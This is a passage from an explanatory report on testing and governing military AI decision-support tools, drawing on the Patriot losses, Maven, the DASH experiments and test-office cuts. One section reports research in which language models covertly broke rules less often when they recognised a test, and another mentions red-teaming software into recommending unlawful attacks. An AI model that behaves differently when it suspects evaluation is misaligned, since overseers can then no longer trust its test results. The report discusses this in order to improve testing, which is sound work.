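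In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both over-reliance on AI advice and aversion to it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then could change their answer after receiving a suggestion that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. A short introductory course could therefore increase over-reliance if it gives new users confidence before they learn where the tool fails.

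Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, because the general public does not operate air defences. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. Each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

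Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, though they concede that it may partly reflect confidence in a first answer. The figure may also include people who had no need to switch. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce, and in many of those the cadet's first answer should already have matched the correct advice. The finding about bad advice is firmer, but it still comes from students at a computer, where mistakes could not kill anyone, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

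The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing under these conditions, and others that testing was still going on. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, although it is sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. An army could create the same misplaced trust by citing a desert test to soldiers in a forest, and might mislead most the soldiers who respond most sensibly to evidence.

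Showing users the evidence behind an answer does not reliably solve this. In the dermatology experiment, doctors judged whether the tool's sources supported its answer. When the tool was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the tool, but in only 2 of 25 cases if none did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Still, a source about the right disease can seem to support the tool's answer when it doesn't, and a busy doctor may not read far enough to notice.

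A tool's reliability can make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Distrusting a tool can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Simply telling that crew to be more sceptical of the system would have been poor advice.

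### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and can recommend or start an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An American F-16 also attacked a Patriot radar, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one, but nobody died.

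The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed these events in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) and found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this might suit a heavy missile attack, when people cannot assess every object in time. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

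Because missiles are so rare among the flights, this is dangerous even with very good software. Suppose the software wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile (an invented figure). Over 41,000 friendly flights it raises 41 false alarms, and if it also detects all nine missiles, only 18% of its alarms are correct. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, it would raise about four false alarms, and if it also detects all the missiles, over 99% of its alarms would be correct. A crew trained for the second war would correctly learn to fire whenever the software raised an alarm.

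Other safeguards were also weak. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge. The board found that this equipment performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. The Pentagon had not fixed the fault, so the differences between the tests and the war were only part of the problem.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew using the software had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and had spent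 too little time on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that defaulted to the automatic settings. The crew did what they had been trained to do, so it would be unfair to call this simply automation bias, if that means a weakness in the operators. Changing what the software classified as a missile, how the display presented it and what the crews practised would have helped more than choosing more suspicious operators.

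The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But a crew that pauses over every alarm could be too slow in a heavy attack. How much crews should trust Patriot depends on the war they are fighting, and they need some way of knowing when to trust it more or less.

### Forty-five seconds for each target

Maven's users have more than a minute to plan most strikes, but they may have many targets to approve. In Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, a US Army targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. In GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each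 target.

The figures of 80 and 30 are one officer's estimate, and a faster review is not necessarily a worse one. If the software puts on one screen what the officer used to look up in several places, the officer could have as much time to think as before. But 45 seconds leaves little time to consider who is inside a truck, beyond checking that the picture shows one.

Speed also increases the number of mistakes per hour, even if the officer is equally careful. Suppose 10% of the suggestions are wrong and the officer catches 80% of those (again with invented figures). The officer wrongly approves 0.6 targets an hour when reviewing 30 suggestions an hour, and 1.6 when reviewing 80. If rushing causes the officer to catch only half of the wrong suggestions at the faster speed, the number of wrongly approved targets rises to 4 an hour.

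According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Reviewing all 5,000 at 80 an hour would take about 63 hours a day, or eight officers on eight-hour shifts. At 30 an hour, it would take 167 hours, or 21 officers. The time available to check each target therefore depends partly on how many people the army assigns. An army that uses the software to cut its targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 has put speed and savings ahead of checking, even if it never stated that choice.

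The US military replies that commanders always make the final decision. This matters for responsibility, and a commander may reject targets that a tired officer has approved. Critics doubt that this is enough. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). There are similar arguments about Israel's Lavender system, whose reported review times are disputed.

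The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the military explained who decides and the witnesses asked whether that person can detect a mistake. A commander with the authority to refuse a target may still approve a mistaken one if everything on the screen comes from the same software. The Army could measure how often this happens by adding suggestions it knows are wrong to an exercise and counting how many of them officers and commanders reject at 30 targets an hour and at 80.

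## Testing a tool under operational conditions

Planting wrong suggestions in an exercise is one part of an operational test, which measures how well ordinary staff do a job with a tool. A developer's test is narrower. In the US Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testers check whether a system meets its specification and contract. Operational testers measure whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat.

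| | Developer's test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Engineers, or nobody | Staff with ordinary training, on an ordinary shift |
| Cases | Stored pictures or reports | Missions that unfold over hours, against an opponent |
| Equipment | Whatever the laboratory has | The radios, screens and data feeds the unit will use |
| What testers score | The tool's answers | The staff's decisions and what follows from them |
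| Who reports the result | The developer or programme office | People who do not answer to either |

A new aircraft goes through the two stages in order and goes back to its engineers if it fails the second. The National Academies concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model after it enters service. They also noted that the Air Force had added Project Maven's tools to systems already in use, outside the usual acquisition process.

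### Choosing missions and conditions

In an invented example, a brigade headquarters has a tool that marks vehicles in drone video and recommends which to attack. The testers first write down a mission, such as destroying, before nightfall, the guns that are shelling a town, without hitting civilian lorries. They also define success and failure in advance, so that they can't look at the results and then pick the measure on which the tool did best.

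Next they list the conditions likely to matter. With four conditions and two settings for each, there are 16 combinations. If each run takes a day and occupies several hundred people, the brigade can't afford them all. Five runs are enough to include every pair of settings at least once:

| Run | Terrain | Sky | Radio links | Enemy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Clear | Working | In the open |
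| 2 | Desert | Cloudy | Jammed | Among decoys |
| 3 | Forest | Clear | Jammed | Among decoys |
| 4 | Forest | Cloudy | Working | Among decoys |
| 5 | Forest | Cloudy | Jammed | In the open |

Runs 2 and 3 both combine jamming with decoys, so either could reveal a fault that appears only when the two coincide. No run in the table combines forest, cloud, jamming and decoys, which would be the hardest conditions, so sensible testers would add a sixth run that does. They would also repeat some runs, because a poor result on one day may be due to a tired crew.

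Designs like this one assume that a tool's behaviour changes gradually between the conditions tested. If the tool finds 90% of vehicles under thin cloud and 80% under thick cloud, testers would expect it to find about 85% under moderate cloud. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions against this assumption. Small changes in input can cause sharp changes in a machine-learning model's output, and its failures may be scattered across the range of conditions instead of at the edges. Standard experimental designs therefore tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is.

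The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental tests recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, by different methods, and the same advice applies to exercises. To find the worst cases, testers can start with a picture the tool gets right, alter it slightly, keep the alterations that make the tool less certain, and repeat until it fails. This is a good way to find failures, but it can't show how common they are because the testers went looking for them. Runs planned in advance can measure average performance but may miss the worst failures.

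Such a search can take thousands of steps, so it needs a simulator. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible. It wants testers to compare a simulator's predictions with physical tests before relying on the simulator.

### Operators, opponents and scores

The brigade's own staff should use the tool, after the same training that other brigades would get. If the supplier's engineers sit beside them fixing problems, the test measures how staff perform with help that other brigades won't have. DOT&E also wants testers to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and surveys are often the only way to do this.

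An opposing force then tries to beat the brigade. Its soldiers can hide vehicles, set out decoys, jam radios and change tactics once they see what works, which the fixed enemy in COA-GPT's video game could not do. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests adding a team that tries to fool the software into recommending unlawful attacks. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing, so he has an interest in more of it. He describes a useful test by his company and CSIS in which language models advised governments in foreign-policy crises. The models recommended escalation more often when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. An army could change the countries in its own planning scenarios to see whether the software's advice changes.

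In an exercise, the testers know where every vehicle is because they put it there. They can therefore score whole decisions, including whether an order arrived in time. Suppose the tool finds 90% of the enemy guns, officers approve attacks on 90% of those, 80% of the orders get through, and 75% of the attacks arrive before the gun moves. The brigade then hits 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 49%, of the guns. Raising detection to 95% would increase this to 51%, while getting 95% of the orders through would increase it to 58%, so the brigade might gain more by spending money on radios. The testers should also have comparable staff attempt similar missions without the tool, to find out whether 49% is an improvement.

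People who do not answer to the developer or the programme manager should then report the results, including the bad ones. Reporting does not help if nobody acts on the results, as happened with the known faults in Patriot's identification equipment.

### DASH-2 and its 6,000 solutions

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to see whether new software could help the crews who direct air battles. The trials were quick, but they used serving operators and compared machines with people.

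The task in DASH-2 was to choose the best available weapon for each identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Not all of the machine plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the sensor needed in the weather conditions, which makes them harder for a busy officer to catch.

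In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This is compatible with Claude's description if the plans people made also had faults. Henley also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That comes to about 300 solutions for each problem, and they are not 300 separate pieces of evidence. If a tool ignores cloud over one target, every solution that relies on a camera there may fail for the same reason. Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample contains with the formula

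effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of solutions, m is the number for each problem, and ρ measures how strongly success or failure on one solution predicts the same for another solution to the same problem. A ρ of 0 means no connection, and 1 means that all 300 succeed or fail together. For 6,000 solutions, of which we suppose 70% are valid:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
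|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 69% to 71% |
| 0.1 | 194 | 64% to 76% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 56% to 84% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% to 90% |

The Air Force has not published ρ, but one of its other figures suggests that errors clustered. Henley reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore made at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations invalid. This is encouraging, since a developer can fix one fault more easily than hundreds, but the 90% is a projection that someone would have to confirm by running the corrected tool on new problems.

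More solutions also take longer to review. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 300 solutions would need 50 minutes per problem. In practice the software would have to rank them and show only a few, so a test should score the ones the officer sees and the one the officer picks. Good solutions are of no use if a poor ranking puts them too far down the list for the officer to see.

### DASH-3 and the 97% score

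In the third experiment, in September 2025, teams had the harder task of producing complete plans, for instance to protect a disabled Navy vessel or move aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best machine's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options from people in the American, Canadian and British forces, who took around 19 minutes.

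Seven teams brought tools, and the Air Force published a score only for the best. The top score tends to overstate a tool's true success rate, even if nobody cheats. Suppose seven tools all have a true success rate of 85% and each attempts 20 problems. By chance, some will score above 85% and some below, and the highest score will average about 95%. To avoid this bias, the Air Force could pick the winner on one set of problems and score it again on another.

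Luck can't explain the whole gap, however. If all seven tools had actually been no better than the people, at 48%, the best would have scored only about 63% on average over 20 problems. The winner was probably much better than the people at this task. But the study compared the best tool with people in general, and the best human team might also have scored well above 48%.

What the 97% means depends on who judged the plans and how they scored them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither account gives the number of plans, the scoring rule or the judges' names, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Software calculates fuel, range and timing reliably, so it would do well if plans were scored on those, but it might not if they were scored on whether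 the enemy would expect them. Two experienced officers could have scored each plan separately without knowing who wrote it, and the Air Force could then have published how often they agreed.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several further caveats. The organisers deliberately put people outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the winning company had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the software and its developers' preparation, and a headquarters working with unformatted data may get a different result.

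The experiment also left out much of the work. Writing options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a decision becomes an executable plan. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers had to tell participants themselves when an airfield had closed. Neither account describes anyone carrying out the plans against an opponent. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

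### The case for comparing tools with people

All these faults matter less when the tool is compared with what it would replace, which is a tired captain with a large spreadsheet and 19 minutes. Critics often compare it with an ideal planner instead. Armies seldom measure how often that captain's plans would work. If the true rate for unfamiliar problems is anywhere near 48%, refusing a tool because it makes mistakes could leave a commander with more of them.

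Some of the caveats strengthen the case for the machines, because people in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems and forget what they read under pressure. This is why Ohlund wanted participants to feel that pressure. Experiments like DASH-3 are valuable partly because they measure the people as well as the software, and they may show that better training or a shorter briefing would help more than either.

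The 48% is still a poor estimate of normal human performance, because the experiment took away the networks and data the crews knew. A stronger test would give experienced crews their usual equipment and have each crew solve some problems alone and others with the tool, in random order. DASH-2 came closer, because its final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes testing software called Mystic Depot, which the Pentagon requested from industry in early 2026. The software would also check whether people and machines together get better mission results than either alone.

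### A new version is a new thing to test

A good result from DASH-3 would apply to the version of the tool tested there. The Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from any one test. For models that keep learning, it wants repeat tests to cover the worst cases as well as the average.

Testers can do part of this cheaply by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Suppose there are 500 of them (figures again invented):

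| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

Suppose a new version of a tool raises accuracy from 90% to 91% but fails on 25 test cases that the old version handled. Users who learned where the old version was reliable will not expect those failures, so someone should look at all 25. If they are scattered, the upgrade may be acceptable. If 20 of them involve vehicles under trees, a brigade in a forest should keep the old version. The testers also have to keep the test cases secret and add new ones, or suppliers may tune their models to them.

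Testing an update on stored cases can't show how officers will react to it. A version that writes more persuasive explanations might lead them to accept more wrong advice, even if its accuracy is unchanged. The Department of Defense would need a smaller exercise to check for this effect, and a full one if the update added a new task. Testers of language models may also have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably besides the one they assigned. The department describes the testing of generative AI as "in its infancy".

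### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported experiments that looked for covert rule-breaking, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less common. A good score in such a test could therefore overstate how well the model will behave in use.

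This might matter for planning tools built on language models, but it is not a concern for a program that only labels vehicles, which cannot reason about why it received a picture. Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real, such as imaginary countries, stand-in data and messages from the organisers that an airfield has closed. The Apollo and OpenAI result is a reason to include real message traffic in tests, remove obvious clues, and check whether the tool behaves differently when the clues are put back. Their study did not cover military planning, so it is not evidence that such tools write worse plans in war.

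### The Pentagon's test offices

In the United States, the army, navy and air force run most operational tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

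Accounts of the office's original size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, adds up to 89. Both sources give 30 as the number left after the order. That number had risen to 45 by January 2026.

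The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes part of the drop to causes other than staff cuts: some programmes had finished testing, others had ended or merged, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some of them in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. GAO identified this as a risk but did not report a case of it happening. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

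Military Times reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects using a fast route for buying new equipment, and that its staff worried the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires.

Meanwhile, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a new strategy on 9 January 2026 to adopt AI sooner. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two provisions that affect testing. In future purchases, the department must treat a supplier's ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not in statute, including those for testing and certification. A software update to an existing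 system may not trigger any of the tests that are required by statute.

Thirty days is enough to run stored cases and some automated searches for failures, but it is very little time to plan an exercise, find a brigade, run five or six days of missions and analyse the results. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and a full test takes three, each report will describe a model the supplier has already replaced.

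Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The Pentagon had also increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, describes a separate GAO report on the division that promotes responsible use of AI. The division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete in April. Mystic Depot could relieve some of this pressure by automating the routine tests, but it is still at the request-for-proposals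 stage.

### British and NATO trials

Britain and NATO face the same choice between speed and scrutiny. According to Callahan, NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The alliance's technology accelerator also includes a network of test centres. The strategy sets common principles, but these alone do not show how thoroughly any member tests a particular tool.

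British forces tested a prototype digital targeting system called Project ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports a claim that the system could cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes, and so help double the army's lethality. An exercise is a sensible place to try a prototype, but judging the speed claim also requires counts of wrong targets from the same exercise and a comparison with British staff using their existing methods.

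### Whether to find faults in the field

In criticism published in June 2026 for talks at the United Nations, Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Commanders have a legal duty to foresee the effects of an attack, which they can't do with a tool whose behaviour nobody has established. Withdrawing a faulty tool later does not protect the people it has already harmed. The organisation wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules and safeguards.

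Defenders of faster adoption reply that a long test can be dangerous, because soldiers go without a useful tool while the opponent changes the conditions the tool was tested for. When he announced his purchasing reforms in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Use in the field also reveals faults that testers did not anticipate. In Ukraine, for example, Maven failed on snow and its suppliers retrained it. The National Academies say that models will certainly meet conditions missing from their training data, and recommend recording those cases and retraining. DOT&E plans to use data from early versions in operation.

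Which side is right depends largely on how common the fault is. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Suppose a tool working at that rate has a fault that makes 2% of its targets wrong (an invented figure). It would produce 20 wrong targets a day, and 80 in total if the army took three days to notice the fault and one more to fix it. A test with 200 cases would have contained about four examples of the fault, which would have given it a good chance of exposing the problem before anyone died.

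The same test would probably miss a fault that affects one target in 5,000, but the tool would produce an example in the field about every five days. The argument for learning in the field is much stronger for a fault this rare, as long as someone notices the example. That is far from certain, because a wrongly chosen target may look correct in the strike report.

Armed forces could get some of the speed without using civilians as test cases. A headquarters could run a targeting tool during real operations and record its recommendations without showing them to officers, as some hospitals do with new alarms. This would expose the tool to real weather and decoys and to badly formatted data. It would not show how officers behave once they can see the recommendations, so the exercise would still be necessary. Somebody would also have to find out which was right when the tool and the officers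 disagreed about a vehicle.

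## Written limits on where a tool may be used

An operational test covers only some missions, places and users, and the staff who receive the tool a year later may not know which. The "Validity Case" that Mukundan and colleagues propose is one way to record what the test covered. Domain restriction means permitting use only in conditions where there is evidence that the tool works, and asking for new evidence before adding other conditions.

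Makers of automated cars already work in roughly this way. They define an "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed a car's driving system for. In 2023 California let Mercedes-Benz offer Drive Pilot, which can drive without the person at the wheel watching the road, but only on certain freeways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain.

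These limits are easy to apply, because the car measures its own speed and anyone can see that it is dark. A decision-support tool needs limits that are just as easy to apply. Here are two versions for an invented program that marks vehicles in drone video:

| | Vague limit | Usable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Supports targeting | Marks possible vehicles for an analyst to check |
| Inputs | Drone imagery | Video from camera A, at heights of 1,000 to 3,000 metres |
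| Conditions | Suitable terrain and weather | Desert or dry farmland, in daylight, with no snow on the ground |
| Users | Trained staff | Analysts who have passed the course, checking at most 30 marks an hour |
| Excluded uses | Any misuse | Deciding whose vehicle it is, recommending attacks, assessing damage |
| Version and evidence | Validated | Version 4.2, tested in May on 2,000 scenes: sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% |
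| Outside the limits | Use with caution | Switch the marks off, search by eye and tell the test team |

An officer could read the whole middle column and still not know whether to switch the program on that morning.

Precise wording can also permit too much. If a statement lists two terrains, two cameras, and day and night as separate items, readers may think it allows all eight combinations even if testers tried only three. Listing the tested combinations is safer. An operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system was designed for, has a similar weakness because it may include conditions in which nobody has tested the system.

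To extend the limits above to cover snow, the test team could run the program silently on snowy video, score its output, try it with analysts, and issue a new statement with the results. Until then, analysts would search snowy ground by eye.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the software kept time. The software used no machine learning, so the auditors could work out exactly how a change of use had made it fail.

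Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed at fixed sites and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look. It then processes signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tenth it counted. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million of them:

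3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds = about 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved from the missile, and the last column expresses this as a share of the gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
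| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 metres | 120% |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which took about 20 hours. The shift grows in proportion to the target's speed, so for an aircraft flying at two-fifths of a Scud's speed, it would have reached 50% only after about 50 hours. A battery that moved every few hours would never have run for close to either length of time. The new task of tracking Scuds and the new practice of staying in one place for long periods each reduced the safety margin.

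Israeli crews recorded data from their batteries and found a 20% shift after eight hours. The Patriot project office in Alabama received this finding on 11 February. It implied a 50% shift after 20 hours, but Army officials did not do the calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran the system for less than eight hours at a time. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

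The project office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was coming, but it didn't specify how many hours counted as very long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

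An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20%. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so three a day would have taken less than five minutes. A restarted battery could have tracked the Scud and fired, though GAO's findings do not prove that it would have destroyed the missile.

### Intended use in civilian law

European and American regulators both base their rules on the use a supplier declares. The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its supplier intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier therefore cannot write narrow instructions and advertise the tool for broader uses. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works.

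The Act also covers changes of purpose. If a company uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, it takes on the legal duties of a supplier and must show that the chatbot is accurate enough for recruitment.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a targeting tool. The Act would apply to an army's image-recognition program if a police force took it over for civilian work.

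In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated intended use, and the maker needs a new authorisation for a major change to that use. The limits in its 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, are close to those in the usable column above. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it names the camera model. Since 2022, US law has also let makers get advance approval for planned changes and the tests they will run before making them.

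But the FDA regulates companies, not how doctors practise medicine. A doctor may use a lawfully sold device for patients or conditions not covered by its label, which is called off-label use. This leaves room for good judgment about a patient whom the original study excluded. But a hospital can also use a tool outside its tested domain for years without anyone collecting the results that would show whether the domain should be wider.

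US law does not classify some decision-support software as a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The rule is sensible if clinicians do review it. However, the dermatologists who gave up correct answers because a source seemed to support the tool were able to read that source.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

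The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials have to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. They have to review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Before use, they also check that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon.

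This is effectively a domain restriction, though the directive does not call it one, and it improves on the car makers' lists by including enemy countermeasures. The weak point is the word "substantially", which the directive does not define. People who want to move a weapon from desert to scrubland could reasonably argue that the difference is small.

The stronger objection is that these rules miss most decision-support tools. The directive applies only to weapons. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose software may point out and rank possible targets for an operator to choose from, but exempts them from the senior review. A missile launcher that highlights vehicles for its crew therefore has to meet the directive's testing rules, while separate software that highlights the same vehicles on a headquarters screen apparently does not.

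Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap and want the Pentagon to extend the directive. They would make a named person accountable for each attack on a target that AI generated or recommended, and require an operator to review every such target at each stage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses a more radical change, which is to treat the software-driven chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right.

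One of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which covers decision-support tools, calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. However, the principle does not make any particular official responsible for stopping a tool that is being used for other purposes.

These limits may change soon. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety rules and human input. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an opposing effort to bring the decision-support tools used for strike planning in Iran under some form of governance.

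### Whether lawyers must review decision support

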